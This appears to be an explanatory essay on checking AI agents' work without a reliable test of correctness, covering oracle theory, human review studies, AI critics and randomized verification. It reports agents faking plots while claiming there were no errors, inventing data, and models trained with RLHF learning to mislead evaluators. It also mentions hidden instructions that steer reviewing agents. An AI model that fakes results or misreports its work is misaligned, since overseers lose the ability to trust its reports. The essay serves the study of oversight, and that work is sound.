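# Verifying the work of AI agents without a reliable test of correctness

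## What is the oracle problem?

In software testing, an oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output for a given input is correct. The oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding this without a reliable oracle. Software engineers have worked on it since the 1970s. AI agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own, writing and running code as they go. They have made the oracle problem an everyday one, because they deliver programs and data analyses that the overseer, the person in charge of the work, could not easily have produced. The overseer still has to decide whether to accept the work.

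In *Vibe physics*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes supervising Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in high-energy theory, using only text instructions. The calculation was new, so there was no published result to check the plots against, and the plots looked fine. When Schwartz examined the work closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. After some repairs, he asked for another check, and Claude reported no further mistakes, but a good-looking plot with uncertainty bands from that stage turned out to be essentially faked. Schwartz considers the finished paper rigorous. It took two weeks instead of the usual year, but it also took more than 110 drafts and repeated checking by a specialist.

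The early plots were subtly wrong outputs, which look right and pass the checks applied to them but violate what the overseer wanted. Testers also distinguish a fault, which is a mistake in the program, from a failure, which is a wrong output that a fault causes. A program can have a fault for years without failing if nobody tries the inputs that trigger it.

### An input and a verdict

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, divides a test into four parts: an input, the program, the output, and the oracle that decides whether the output is correct. Its running example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Suppose the function returns "false" for 1900. A tester who knows the full rule accepts this answer, because years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. A tester who remembers only that every fourth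 year is a leap year wrongly rejects it. The input was suitable in both cases, but the verdict depended on which rule the tester used as the oracle.

Generating test inputs is easier to automate than judging whether the outputs are correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey of the field, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) count nearly four decades of research on generating inputs and find that methods for automatically judging outputs are much less developed. They trace the term "test oracle" to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). Three years later, Howden defined the oracle as an external mechanism for checking test output, such as tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of the design. Most testing theory assumed that the tester had an oracle. In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen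 and Heimdahl (2011) still described the oracle as "largely overlooked" in earlier work on the foundations of testing.

Elaine Weyuker had challenged that assumption in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982). She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if one exists in principle but is too hard to use in practice, and she named three kinds:

- Programs that people write in order to find out the answer. If they already had the answer, they would not need the program. Schwartz's calculation belongs here.
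- Programs that produce so much output that nobody can check all of it.
- Programs whose tester has misunderstood the task. Such a tester compares the output with a different specification from the real one (the specification being the statement of what the work is supposed to do), and may approve wrong results with full confidence.

A large data analysis written by an agent can easily be all three at once. Patel and Hierons (2018) note in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* that researchers now use "non-testable" and "oracle problem" interchangeably.

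The name "non-testable" is somewhat misleading because, as Weyuker herself pointed out, testers can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. On his site DevelopSense, the testing consultant Michael Bolton gives the example of the cosine function, whose value always lies between −1 and 1. An output of 4.2 must therefore be wrong, but an output of 0.42 passes the same check and may also be wrong. Bolton concludes that an oracle is a way to recognise a problem, and that no number of passed tests proves a program correct.

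### Where oracles come from

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by the source of the verdict.

A specified oracle comes from a formal statement of what the program must do. For example, a stack is a data structure in which the last item added is the first removed. One formal statement about stacks is that adding an item and then removing the top item leaves the stack unchanged, unless it was already full. A computer can check this on any number of stacks. Specified oracles were the largest group in the survey, with 317 publications. However, the survey notes that practitioners often write no specification at all.

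A derived oracle comes from some other artefact, such as the program's documentation, an earlier version of it, or a second program for the same job. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes a physicist supervising an agent that wrote cosmology software. The results could be tested against CLASS-PT, an established program that served as the reference implementation, meaning that it was treated as correct for the comparison. This made the code much more trustworthy, but the agent never evaluated its overall approach unprompted. A derived oracle is also only as reliable as its source. If a new version of a program copies a fault from the earlier version, the two agree and the comparison does not reveal the fault. Whether agreement between separately written programs is stronger evidence of correctness is an empirical question. Derived oracles also include metamorphic relations, which are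 required relations between the outputs for related inputs. For example, a program that computes eˣ should give results for 0.3 and −0.3 that multiply to 1.

An implicit oracle requires no knowledge of the particular program. The usual example is checking for crashes, which are errors in nearly any software. Such oracles take almost no effort to apply, but they miss outputs that are subtly wrong.

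When none of these suffices, the last resort is for a human to judge the output. Only 56 of the 694 publications dealt with this situation. People bring informal expectations and unwritten knowledge of the subject, such as the sense that a hospital with 40 beds did not admit 90,000 patients last year. But they are slow, and their judgement is limited, especially on work they could not have done themselves.

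Language models have added a source of oracles that the 2015 survey did not include. Mughal and Bilal point out that two automatic checks can have identical text even though one encodes a written requirement and the other only what a model absorbed in training. Just over half of the studies they reviewed reach a verdict without a specification. They advise asking what one would cite to defend the verdict of any such oracle. This is good advice for an overseer too, because a long list of passed checks doesn't show what the verdicts are based on.

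### Two ways to be wrong

An oracle can err by rejecting correct work, called a false alarm, or by accepting wrong work, called a missed fault.

Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness formally by imagining a perfect oracle G, the ground truth, which nobody has outside trivial cases. D(a) means that a real oracle D accepts the behaviour a, and G(a) means that a is correct. D is *sound* if D(a) implies G(a), which rules out missed faults, and *complete* if G(a) implies D(a), which rules out false alarms. Real oracles cannot in general be both, though either property is trivial to achieve alone. An oracle that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete.

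A sensible check can still accept wrong outputs. Suppose an agent delivers a function that should sort a list of numbers in ascending order, and the overseer checks that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before. Every correct output passes this check. But given [3, 1, 2], a program that returns [1, 2] also passes, and so does one that always returns an empty list. "The output is sorted" is a partial oracle, meaning that it can reject some wrong outputs but cannot confirm that an output is right. The overseer must also check that the output contains exactly the elements of the input, each the same number of times. For plain numbers, any output that meets both conditions is correct, so the overseer doesn't need an answer key. Few tasks have such a short and complete list of conditions.

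False alarms add up quickly. If each of *n* tests wrongly rejects a correct program with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one rejects it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a hundred tests and *p* = 0.7%, that is about one half. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) reports a similar pattern. An AI model built three small software services, and the same model, in a fresh context without the builder's conversation, wrote tests for them. All 15 finished programs passed a separate set of hidden tests, which were kept from the agent and run afterwards. In the most thorough arrangement, only 0.7% of the verifier's tests were wrong. Yet blocking a release if any test failed would have blocked 8 of the 15 programs, even after the researchers corrected for a defect in their own test-running software. An overseer who meets that many false alarms will start to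 ignore failed tests, including some that have found real errors.

### Measuring an oracle with deliberate faults

Since testers can't know the ground truth, they measure missed faults indirectly. They take a program they trust, make altered copies, or mutants, that each contain one small fault, and run the tests on each mutant. The mutation score is the share of these faults that the tests detect.

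Take a simple sort that makes repeated passes through a list and swaps neighbours that are out of order. The input is [2, 3, 1, 1] and the correct output [1, 1, 2, 3]. Four mutants, judged by four oracles of increasing strength, give the following:

| Inserted fault | Output | No crash | In order | In order, same length | In order, same elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads past the end of the list | crash | caught | caught | caught | caught |
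| Stops after a single pass | [2, 1, 1, 3] | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| Drops repeated elements | [1, 2, 3] | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Overwrites the last element with its neighbour | [1, 1, 2, 2] | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| **Mutation score** | | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |

The input is the same throughout, so the differences come from the oracle alone. In ordinary use the score also depends on the inputs, because a mutant can survive when no input reaches the altered line. The score still measures more than coverage does. Coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests execute, and tests with no oracle can reach full coverage.

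Some mutants are not faulty. For example, if the sort makes a fixed number of passes, a mutant that also swaps equal numbers produces the same output, so no test could or should detect the change. Testers try not to count these equivalent mutants. To do this, Sion and April excluded any mutant that neither their visible tests (those available to the agent while it works) nor their hidden tests detected.

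The mutation score also depends on which faults were inserted. In the same study, the builder's own tests reached a median mutation score of 95.2% on mechanically generated mutants, but found only 85.1% of 46 faults designed to be realistic. The builder's tests missed two of the designed faults in every run. One of them tied the key that prevents double payments to a login session instead of to the user, so a customer who logged in again and retried could pay twice. The builder had written this part correctly but never tested it. Sion and April cite evidence that detecting mutants correlates with detecting real faults, but warn that inserted faults may not resemble the ones agents make. A high mutation score is therefore weaker evidence of good tests than it appears, though a low score is still a clear bad sign.

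### Three questions that testing tends to merge

Swapping equal elements when sorting is harmless in a list of numbers, but in a list of customers sorted by surname, it can put two people called Smith out of the order in which they joined. Whether that is a fault depends on what the user wanted, which a reviewer cannot determine from the program alone.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson drew the necessary distinctions in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), and the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary, condenses their definitions. A requirement expresses what the customer desires. A domain assumption describes the surroundings as they are, whatever the software does. A specification describes behaviour that a developer can implement directly and that helps to satisfy the requirement. Zave writes that for requirements the environment "is the only thing",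 since what people want concerns the world and not the inside of the machine. In symbols, with P for the program, S for the specification, W for the assumptions and R for the requirement, success takes two conditions:

P ⊨ S and S ∧ W ⊨ R

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies" in the first formula and "guarantees" in the second. An overseer must therefore ask whether the program meets the specification, whether the specification captures what was wanted, and whether the assumptions about the program's environment are true.

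*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) uses Jackson's example of a requirement that reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, should work only while the plane is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense this directly, so the specification says to enable reverse thrust if and only if the wheel sensors send pulses. The specification relies on two assumptions: that the sensors pulse exactly when the wheels turn, and that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer did not detect the landing, so the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the plane overran the runway and caught fire. Two people died. Easterbrook counts the computer's failure to detect the landing as one major factor among several. In his simplified version, the second assumption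 was false because the plane was moving on the runway without its wheels turning. The program did exactly what the specification demanded, so a tester working from that specification could run a million tests without finding a fault.

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) gives a recent example of the middle question. An agent asked to implement a scientific model from a published description tends to reproduce the description's errors, so the code meets a specification that is wrong. Nearly all automatic techniques check only whether the program meets the specification. The other two questions require someone who knows what the work is for and how the world around it behaves.

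### What agents change

The oracle problem predates AI agents, but agents make it worse in several ways, one of which is the volume of code they produce. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) observes that the bottleneck in scientific programming appears to be shifting from writing code to verifying it, and Sion and April argue that line-by-line review cannot keep pace. They propose that the overseer examine evidence about the code instead, which makes the quality of that evidence the central issue.

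The work is also harder to judge. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) found that AI-written simulation code failed silently 42% of the time across 134 test cases in 12 scientific fields, giving a wrong answer with no sign of trouble. The wrong answers looked as plausible as the right ones. Automated mathematical checks reduced the rate to 1.5%, so partial oracles that take little effort to use can be very effective where the theory to support them exists. How confident an agent sounds does little to help find the remaining errors. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* describes an agent that had to read experimental measurements off a published figure. It invented part of the data and expressed no doubt about the result.

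The same agent now often supplies both the work and the evidence that it is correct, and this is the change that bears most directly on the oracle problem. The agent reads the specification, writes the program and the tests, chooses the expected outputs and reports that everything passes. Sion and April point out that if it has misread the specification, its program and tests can agree and both be wrong. The agent is then in the position of Weyuker's misinformed tester, except that it also wrote the program. Sion and April's experiment did not catch an agent doing this, since the builder's programs were all correct. But the builder's tests covered only the behaviour it had thought to test, so a later change could have broken the rest without any test failing.

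## How well do people judge work they could not have produced?

When an agent writes both a program and its tests, a human reader may be the only check that does not come from the agent. Software teams have long relied on code review, in which someone other than the author reads a change before it goes into the product. Michael Fagan formalised the practice at IBM in 1976 as a multi-stage inspection. Today a developer usually submits a proposed set of changes, called a pull request, and a few colleagues read it on screen, comment and approve it. Because the reader acts as the oracle, researchers can measure readers much as they measure tests, by planting known faults and counting how many the readers find.

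### What people catch and miss

Professional developers miss many problems even in small programs they could easily have written. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues asked 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience, to review short programs such as a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe. The researchers had inserted 48 issues across 12 programs. Reviewers working unaided found a median of 50% of the issues in the programs they reviewed. Most of these issues made the code harder to maintain without making its output wrong, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often reviewers catch wrong outputs.

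*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, could judge assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a condition that the computer checks automatically, in this case one that a function's output had to meet. Participants saw short functions, each paired with an assertion, and decided whether the assertion suited the function. They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether they were right or wrong.

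The hardest example concerned a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1]. The incorrect assertion did not remove repeats from the first list, so it required [1, 1] and would have failed on the right answer. Only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the error. Of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function, 92% accepted it.

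These rates imply that a programmer's approval is weak evidence that an assertion is correct. A reviewer with the average rates from this experiment would accept 73.9% of correct assertions and 51.0% of incorrect ones. If 80% of an agent's assertions were correct, about 85% of the ones the reviewer accepted would be correct, which is hardly better than the 80% before review.

Neither programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted who did well. Plain-language comments explaining the assertion did not help overall. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, participants judged less accurately than with an exact comment and felt more confident than with no comment. An agent's fluent summary of its own work may therefore make an overseer more confident without helping them judge the work.

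Kaufman and Murali also listened to ten programmers thinking aloud. The programmers judged an assertion to be wrong in 29 cases. In 18 of these, they had worked through an input that would break it, but usually only to confirm a suspicion they already had. Of the 12 judgements that relied at least partly on intuition, 7 were wrong. Looking for a breaking input before forming an opinion seems sensible, though the experiment did not test the effect of telling programmers to do so.

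Someone supervising an agent is in a harder position, because the agent usually hands over finished work with its checks already passing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks did not detect. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some came across evidence of it but misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one said they checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

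Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code probably won't fix this. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) labelled some human-written code as AI-generated and tracked reviewers' eyes. Reviewers spent longer on the labelled code but did not scrutinise it more thoroughly. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) had reviewers judge the same code under different labels. Labels about the author's seniority affected their judgements, but labels about AI use did not.

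### Readers without the technical skill

The participants in the studies so far could all program. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied people who could not have done the work themselves. Ten marketing and sales professionals, none with professional experience in programming or data science, looked for shortcomings in eight AI analyses of a television maker's sales. They read a plain-language account of the methods and results, which the researchers had checked against the code. A note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus worth 75% of the basic pay.

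Even so, the ten participants did not consistently catch any of the flaws, and each missed some that could have led to bad decisions. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 and estimate the effect on sales. It tried only $1,000, and half of the participants noticed. In another, it explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. Most participants missed this, although spotting it requires knowledge of marketing rather than statistics.

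Participants noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions. Omissions are probably the main difficulty for someone who could not have produced the work, since a person who has never done an analysis has no list of steps to compare it with. In a second survey, with 18 new participants, Virk and Liu set out the AI's steps under separate headings, and eight of nine readers noticed the untested prices. When they also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine did, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracting. On some other tasks the alternatives seemed to help. The groups are too small to show which presentation is best. The AI was a 2024 model that made cruder mistakes than current ones, but readers' difficulty with omissions does not depend on which model made them.

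### Training a model on human approval

Mistakes in judging a system's work matter more if they shape the system itself. Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, this process rewards the model for answers that look right even when they are wrong.

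Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes wrong answers harder to spot. They used two tasks:

- **Question answering.** The model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators were experienced readers hired online, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them.
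- **Programming.** The model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The ten evaluators were computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience. They had ten minutes to judge whether the program was correct, and could write their own tests and run it.

For each task, evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version they were seeing. The correct verdicts came from readers without a time limit and from test suites averaging 34 tests per program.

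The researchers tried two training signals for question answering. One imitated human judgements on this task, and the other came from users' general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human ratings to train on for programming, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They used two because evaluators in a pilot had written about 2.4 simple tests per program.

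| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific judgements | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Question answering, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely made the models more accurate, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers afterwards. When the model had been trained on task-specific judgements, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

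On the reading task, the trained model gave more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence, including made-up statistics. On the programming task, its wrong programs were more tangled and had fewer separate, named parts. Evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on three to five tests of their own, which the programs passed. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test suite and the original model's passed 58.3%. But the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the original model's failed early.

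The programming result follows partly from the design, since Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing easy tests and then had people judge it largely with easy tests. But the reward was a fair approximation of how the evaluators judged. After ten minutes of review, the students' verdicts correlated more strongly with passing the two simple tests (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49), so their review was little more informative than the tests. When the researchers instead trained models on actual correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

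The models in this study were small even for 2024 and are now far out of date. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 described above show that people also accept wrong work from other models, so there is good evidence for this human weakness. But those experiments did not compare models before and after RLHF, so they do not show how much current training adds to the problem.

### AI critics

One response is to give the reader an AI critic, a model that points out possible faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one from OpenAI called CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family trained to comment on code from ChatGPT. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and had to confirm that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Raters could then check whether a critique had found the known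 bug, which is much easier than judging a critique when nobody knows what is wrong with the code.

The human reviewers in the comparison were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. For naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they sometimes did not know a particular software library. They add that some people could surely have beaten the models.

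Both critic models also reported more trivial or non-existent bugs than the contractors did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer non-existent problems than CriticGPT did alone. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own.

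CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. Contractors who reviewed answers that CriticGPT had criticised found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the 24% comes only from answers it had picked out. The other 76% of those answers did not receive a much lower rating, despite the criticism.

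Tufano and colleagues got less encouraging results when they also had developers start from a review written by GPT-4. These developers found a median of 50% of the inserted issues, the same as without help, and saved no time. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the issues on average, and the developers added few of the rest. One issue GPT-4 missed was a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of base 16. The developers tended to stay near the lines GPT-4 had marked, and commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for developers without an AI review.

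In a third condition, the developers received a list of every inserted issue, presented as the work of an AI, and they kept nearly all of them. So the developers could recognise a good criticism, but an incomplete list discouraged them from searching further. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the human has submitted their own, which an overseer can do without extra resources.

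### How good are current AI reviewers?

Recall is the share of real faults that a reviewer finds, and precision is the share of the reviewer's comments that point to real faults.

AI agents' recall in finding bugs has improved quickly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,800 past pull requests that had introduced bugs that people later confirmed and fixed. They gave AI agents each pull request and the surrounding code without telling them that there was a bug. On the 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, the best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, named the known bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. The figure for a model from five months earlier was 47.7%.

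The agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that a reader can recognise only by knowing distant parts of the code. On private code from a large company, where such knowledge matters more, their performance dropped by as much as 25.5%. Like people, the agents spent most of their time reading, and the best one ran code in only 9.7% of its steps. Some agents accepted misleading comments or descriptions in the pull request.

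This benchmark does not measure precision. Each task has one known bug, so a comment that doesn't match it may be a false alarm or may describe an unrecorded bug. Evidence from workplaces is older and indirect. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers closed 26.2% of an AI reviewer's comments without acting on them. This figure only approximates the share of wrong comments, because busy developers ignore some good advice and follow some trivial advice.

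Some faults can't be found by reading the code alone. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small experiment with one planted bug in each of five functions. AI reviewers found between 0% and 100% of the bugs, depending on the model and on how much knowledge of the field was needed to spot them. One function used the wrong interpolation method to calculate a rate between known values. In all five runs, the AI reviewer raised concerns about whether the data were sorted, then declared the calculation correct. The code competently implemented the wrong rule, so only someone who knew the right rule could have objected. Five functions are too few to establish a general detection rate, but the example matches a common worry about agents' scientific and financial work.

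### More code, the same number of readers

Laboratory studies give participants a few tasks and enough time to do them. At work, agents also increase the amount people have to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 they had roughly done so. The company's total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

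As the number of pull requests grew, the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests, so they rose from somewhat over half to about 70% of those that a person reviewed. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, and almost all the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

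Approving a change without comment is not always careless, because some changes are simple and correct. AI-written pull requests also received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones from the same developers in the same month, and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. So reviewers were reading a smaller share of all code, rather than neglecting AI code in particular.

It is less clear whether reduced human review lowered quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes did not seem to need more follow-up fixes. Human review may not have been catching much before. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and subtle errors can go unnoticed for a long time, especially when fewer people look. The data from He and colleagues therefore rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one. The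 company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so its experience may not be typical.

### Should human review end?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that companies should stop requiring human review for most changes. Review usually aims to find defects, enforce a common style, spread knowledge, and keep the team aware of what is changing, and Monperrus argues that agents can now do all of this at lower cost. Monperrus considers having agents write code and people review it a dead end, because the code looks plausible and passes its tests, careful review takes too long, and people approve changes without understanding them. Instead, a separate agent would review each change, and people would step in when that agent is unsure or the risk is high. The software company StrongDM has gone further. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations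 to Code Review Practices* (2026), it instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

The evidence supports much of what Monperrus says about people. Dissanayake and colleagues observed people confidently approving silent defects, and He and colleagues observed overloaded reviewers. When reviewers have no time to read the work, requiring their signature mainly creates a record that they signed.

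The case that agents can take over review is weaker. Monperrus relies heavily on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair known problems in real software and existing tests check the repair. A reviewer has to notice a problem that nobody has reported and that may have no test. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that human and agent reviewers miss different bugs. Their best agent found 64.2% of the bugs discovered only after human reviewers had accepted the change, but it missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before acceptance. Removing either kind of reviewer would let more bugs into the product, at least in projects where the human reviewers have time to read the changes.

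One objection is that agents may approve a fault without any sign of doubt, so Monperrus would require several agents to agree. This helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Another is that an attacker could hide instructions in a comment to make the reviewing agent approve a harmful change, and Monperrus concedes that no complete defence exists. Monperrus would keep human approval where the law requires a named person to answer for the code.

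Apart from the faults people find, the strongest reason to keep them reading may be that it maintains their ability to judge. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) warns that full automation would neglect the shared knowledge and sense of joint ownership that review creates. Monperrus replies that agents can explain any change on request, in more detail than a busy colleague would, though some of the value of informal conversation would be lost. Two experiments give some reason to doubt that explanations are enough. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), participants built a web application either with an agent that wrote the code or with a chatbot while writing the code themselves. Those with the agent were more productive but understood their own code less well, as measured by questions about it and a further task done without the agent. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment,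 even accurate explanations did not improve people's judgement. An overseer who has stopped reading may later be unable to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

Monperrus also makes an exception for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. This exception could be very large, because much of what people want from a program is never written down. The interpolation error shows what happens when the reviewer doesn't know the relevant rule either, and people don't reliably apply the rules they do know, as when the marketers overlooked the holidays. Still, an overseer who looks specifically for mismatches with unwritten requirements is using knowledge that the agent may not have. Many developers already seem to be moving in this direction. In *Level Up!*, only 14% disagreed that their reviews had shifted towards questions of design and intent.

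The two sides differ mostly over whether human review should be the default. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* proposes that a designated person decide whether the AI's review is enough for each change, based on how critical or complex it is. He et al. advise companies to settle in advance which changes may skip human review, and to track which code people no longer read. Researchers know little about what would most help the remaining reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for experiments on whether records of testing, stated reasons for a change, or a second AI's review improve human reviewers' judgments.

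## When is an answer easier to check than to produce?

For some tasks, a short calculation shows whether an answer is right. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given the answer 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. An overseer with such a check doesn't need to know how to do the task, trust the agent that did it, or read through unfamiliar work, which people often judge badly.

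### Checking a matrix product at random

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two matrices A and B with n rows and n columns each, the usual method pairs every row of A with every column of B, multiplies the matching entries and adds them up. This takes n³ multiplications, which is a trillion for n = 10,000. Suppose an agent delivers a matrix C and reports that it equals AB. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check this without multiplying A by B:

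1. Draw a random vector r, a column of n numbers that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Compute Br, then multiply the result by A to get A(Br).
3. Compute Cr.
4. Reject C if A(Br) and Cr differ.

If C really is AB, the two results agree for every r, so the check never raises a false alarm.

For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the agent's C has 51 in place of 50. There are only four vectors to draw:

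| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | missed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

One round misses this error half the time, and it misses no error more often than that, whatever the size of the matrix. Let D = AB − C. The check misses the error only if every entry of Dr is 0. Because C is wrong, D has at least one entry d that is not 0, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr then equals d·rⱼ + s, where s is the sum of the terms from the other columns. Whatever s is, the entry equals s if rⱼ is 0 and s + d if rⱼ is 1. At most one of these values can be 0, because they differ, and rⱼ takes each value with probability 1/2. A round therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2. Twenty rounds with fresh vectors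 all miss it with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

The probability comes entirely from the overseer's random draws. How well an ordinary test suite works depends on which faults the program has, but this bound holds even for an error that someone designed to escape the check, provided they could not predict r. An agent that knew r would be (1, 0) could fill the second column of C with anything without being caught.

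Each round multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 10,000, twenty rounds take about six billion, compared with a trillion for the usual way of producing C. Until recently, nobody knew whether a better method of multiplying could close this gap. The best known methods needed about n^2.37 operations, and many researchers expected the limit to be close to n², the number needed just to write down the answer. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the AI-generated proof from November 2026 that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Multiplying large matrices therefore takes about n^2.25 operations, and no method can do fundamentally better.

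Checking a matrix product provably takes less computation than producing one, once the matrices are large enough. For n × n matrices, the proved advantage is a factor of n^0.25, which is only 10 when n is 10,000, too small to offset twenty rounds of checking. The practical advantage is much larger because ordinary software multiplies matrices using methods that take closer to n³ steps.

Most scientific software rounds its numbers, so A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when C is right. The overseer has to tolerate small differences, and can therefore miss a small error in C. The check also covers only the multiplication. If the agent loaded last year's data into A but multiplied correctly, C still passes every round.

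### Checkers and certificates

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such checks in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their program checker is a second program that checks a single output of the first. It must accept the output with high probability if the first program is correct on all inputs, and reject it with high probability if the output is wrong. The checker must also be substantially faster than any known program for the task. This rules out a checker that solves the task again, perhaps with the same mistake.

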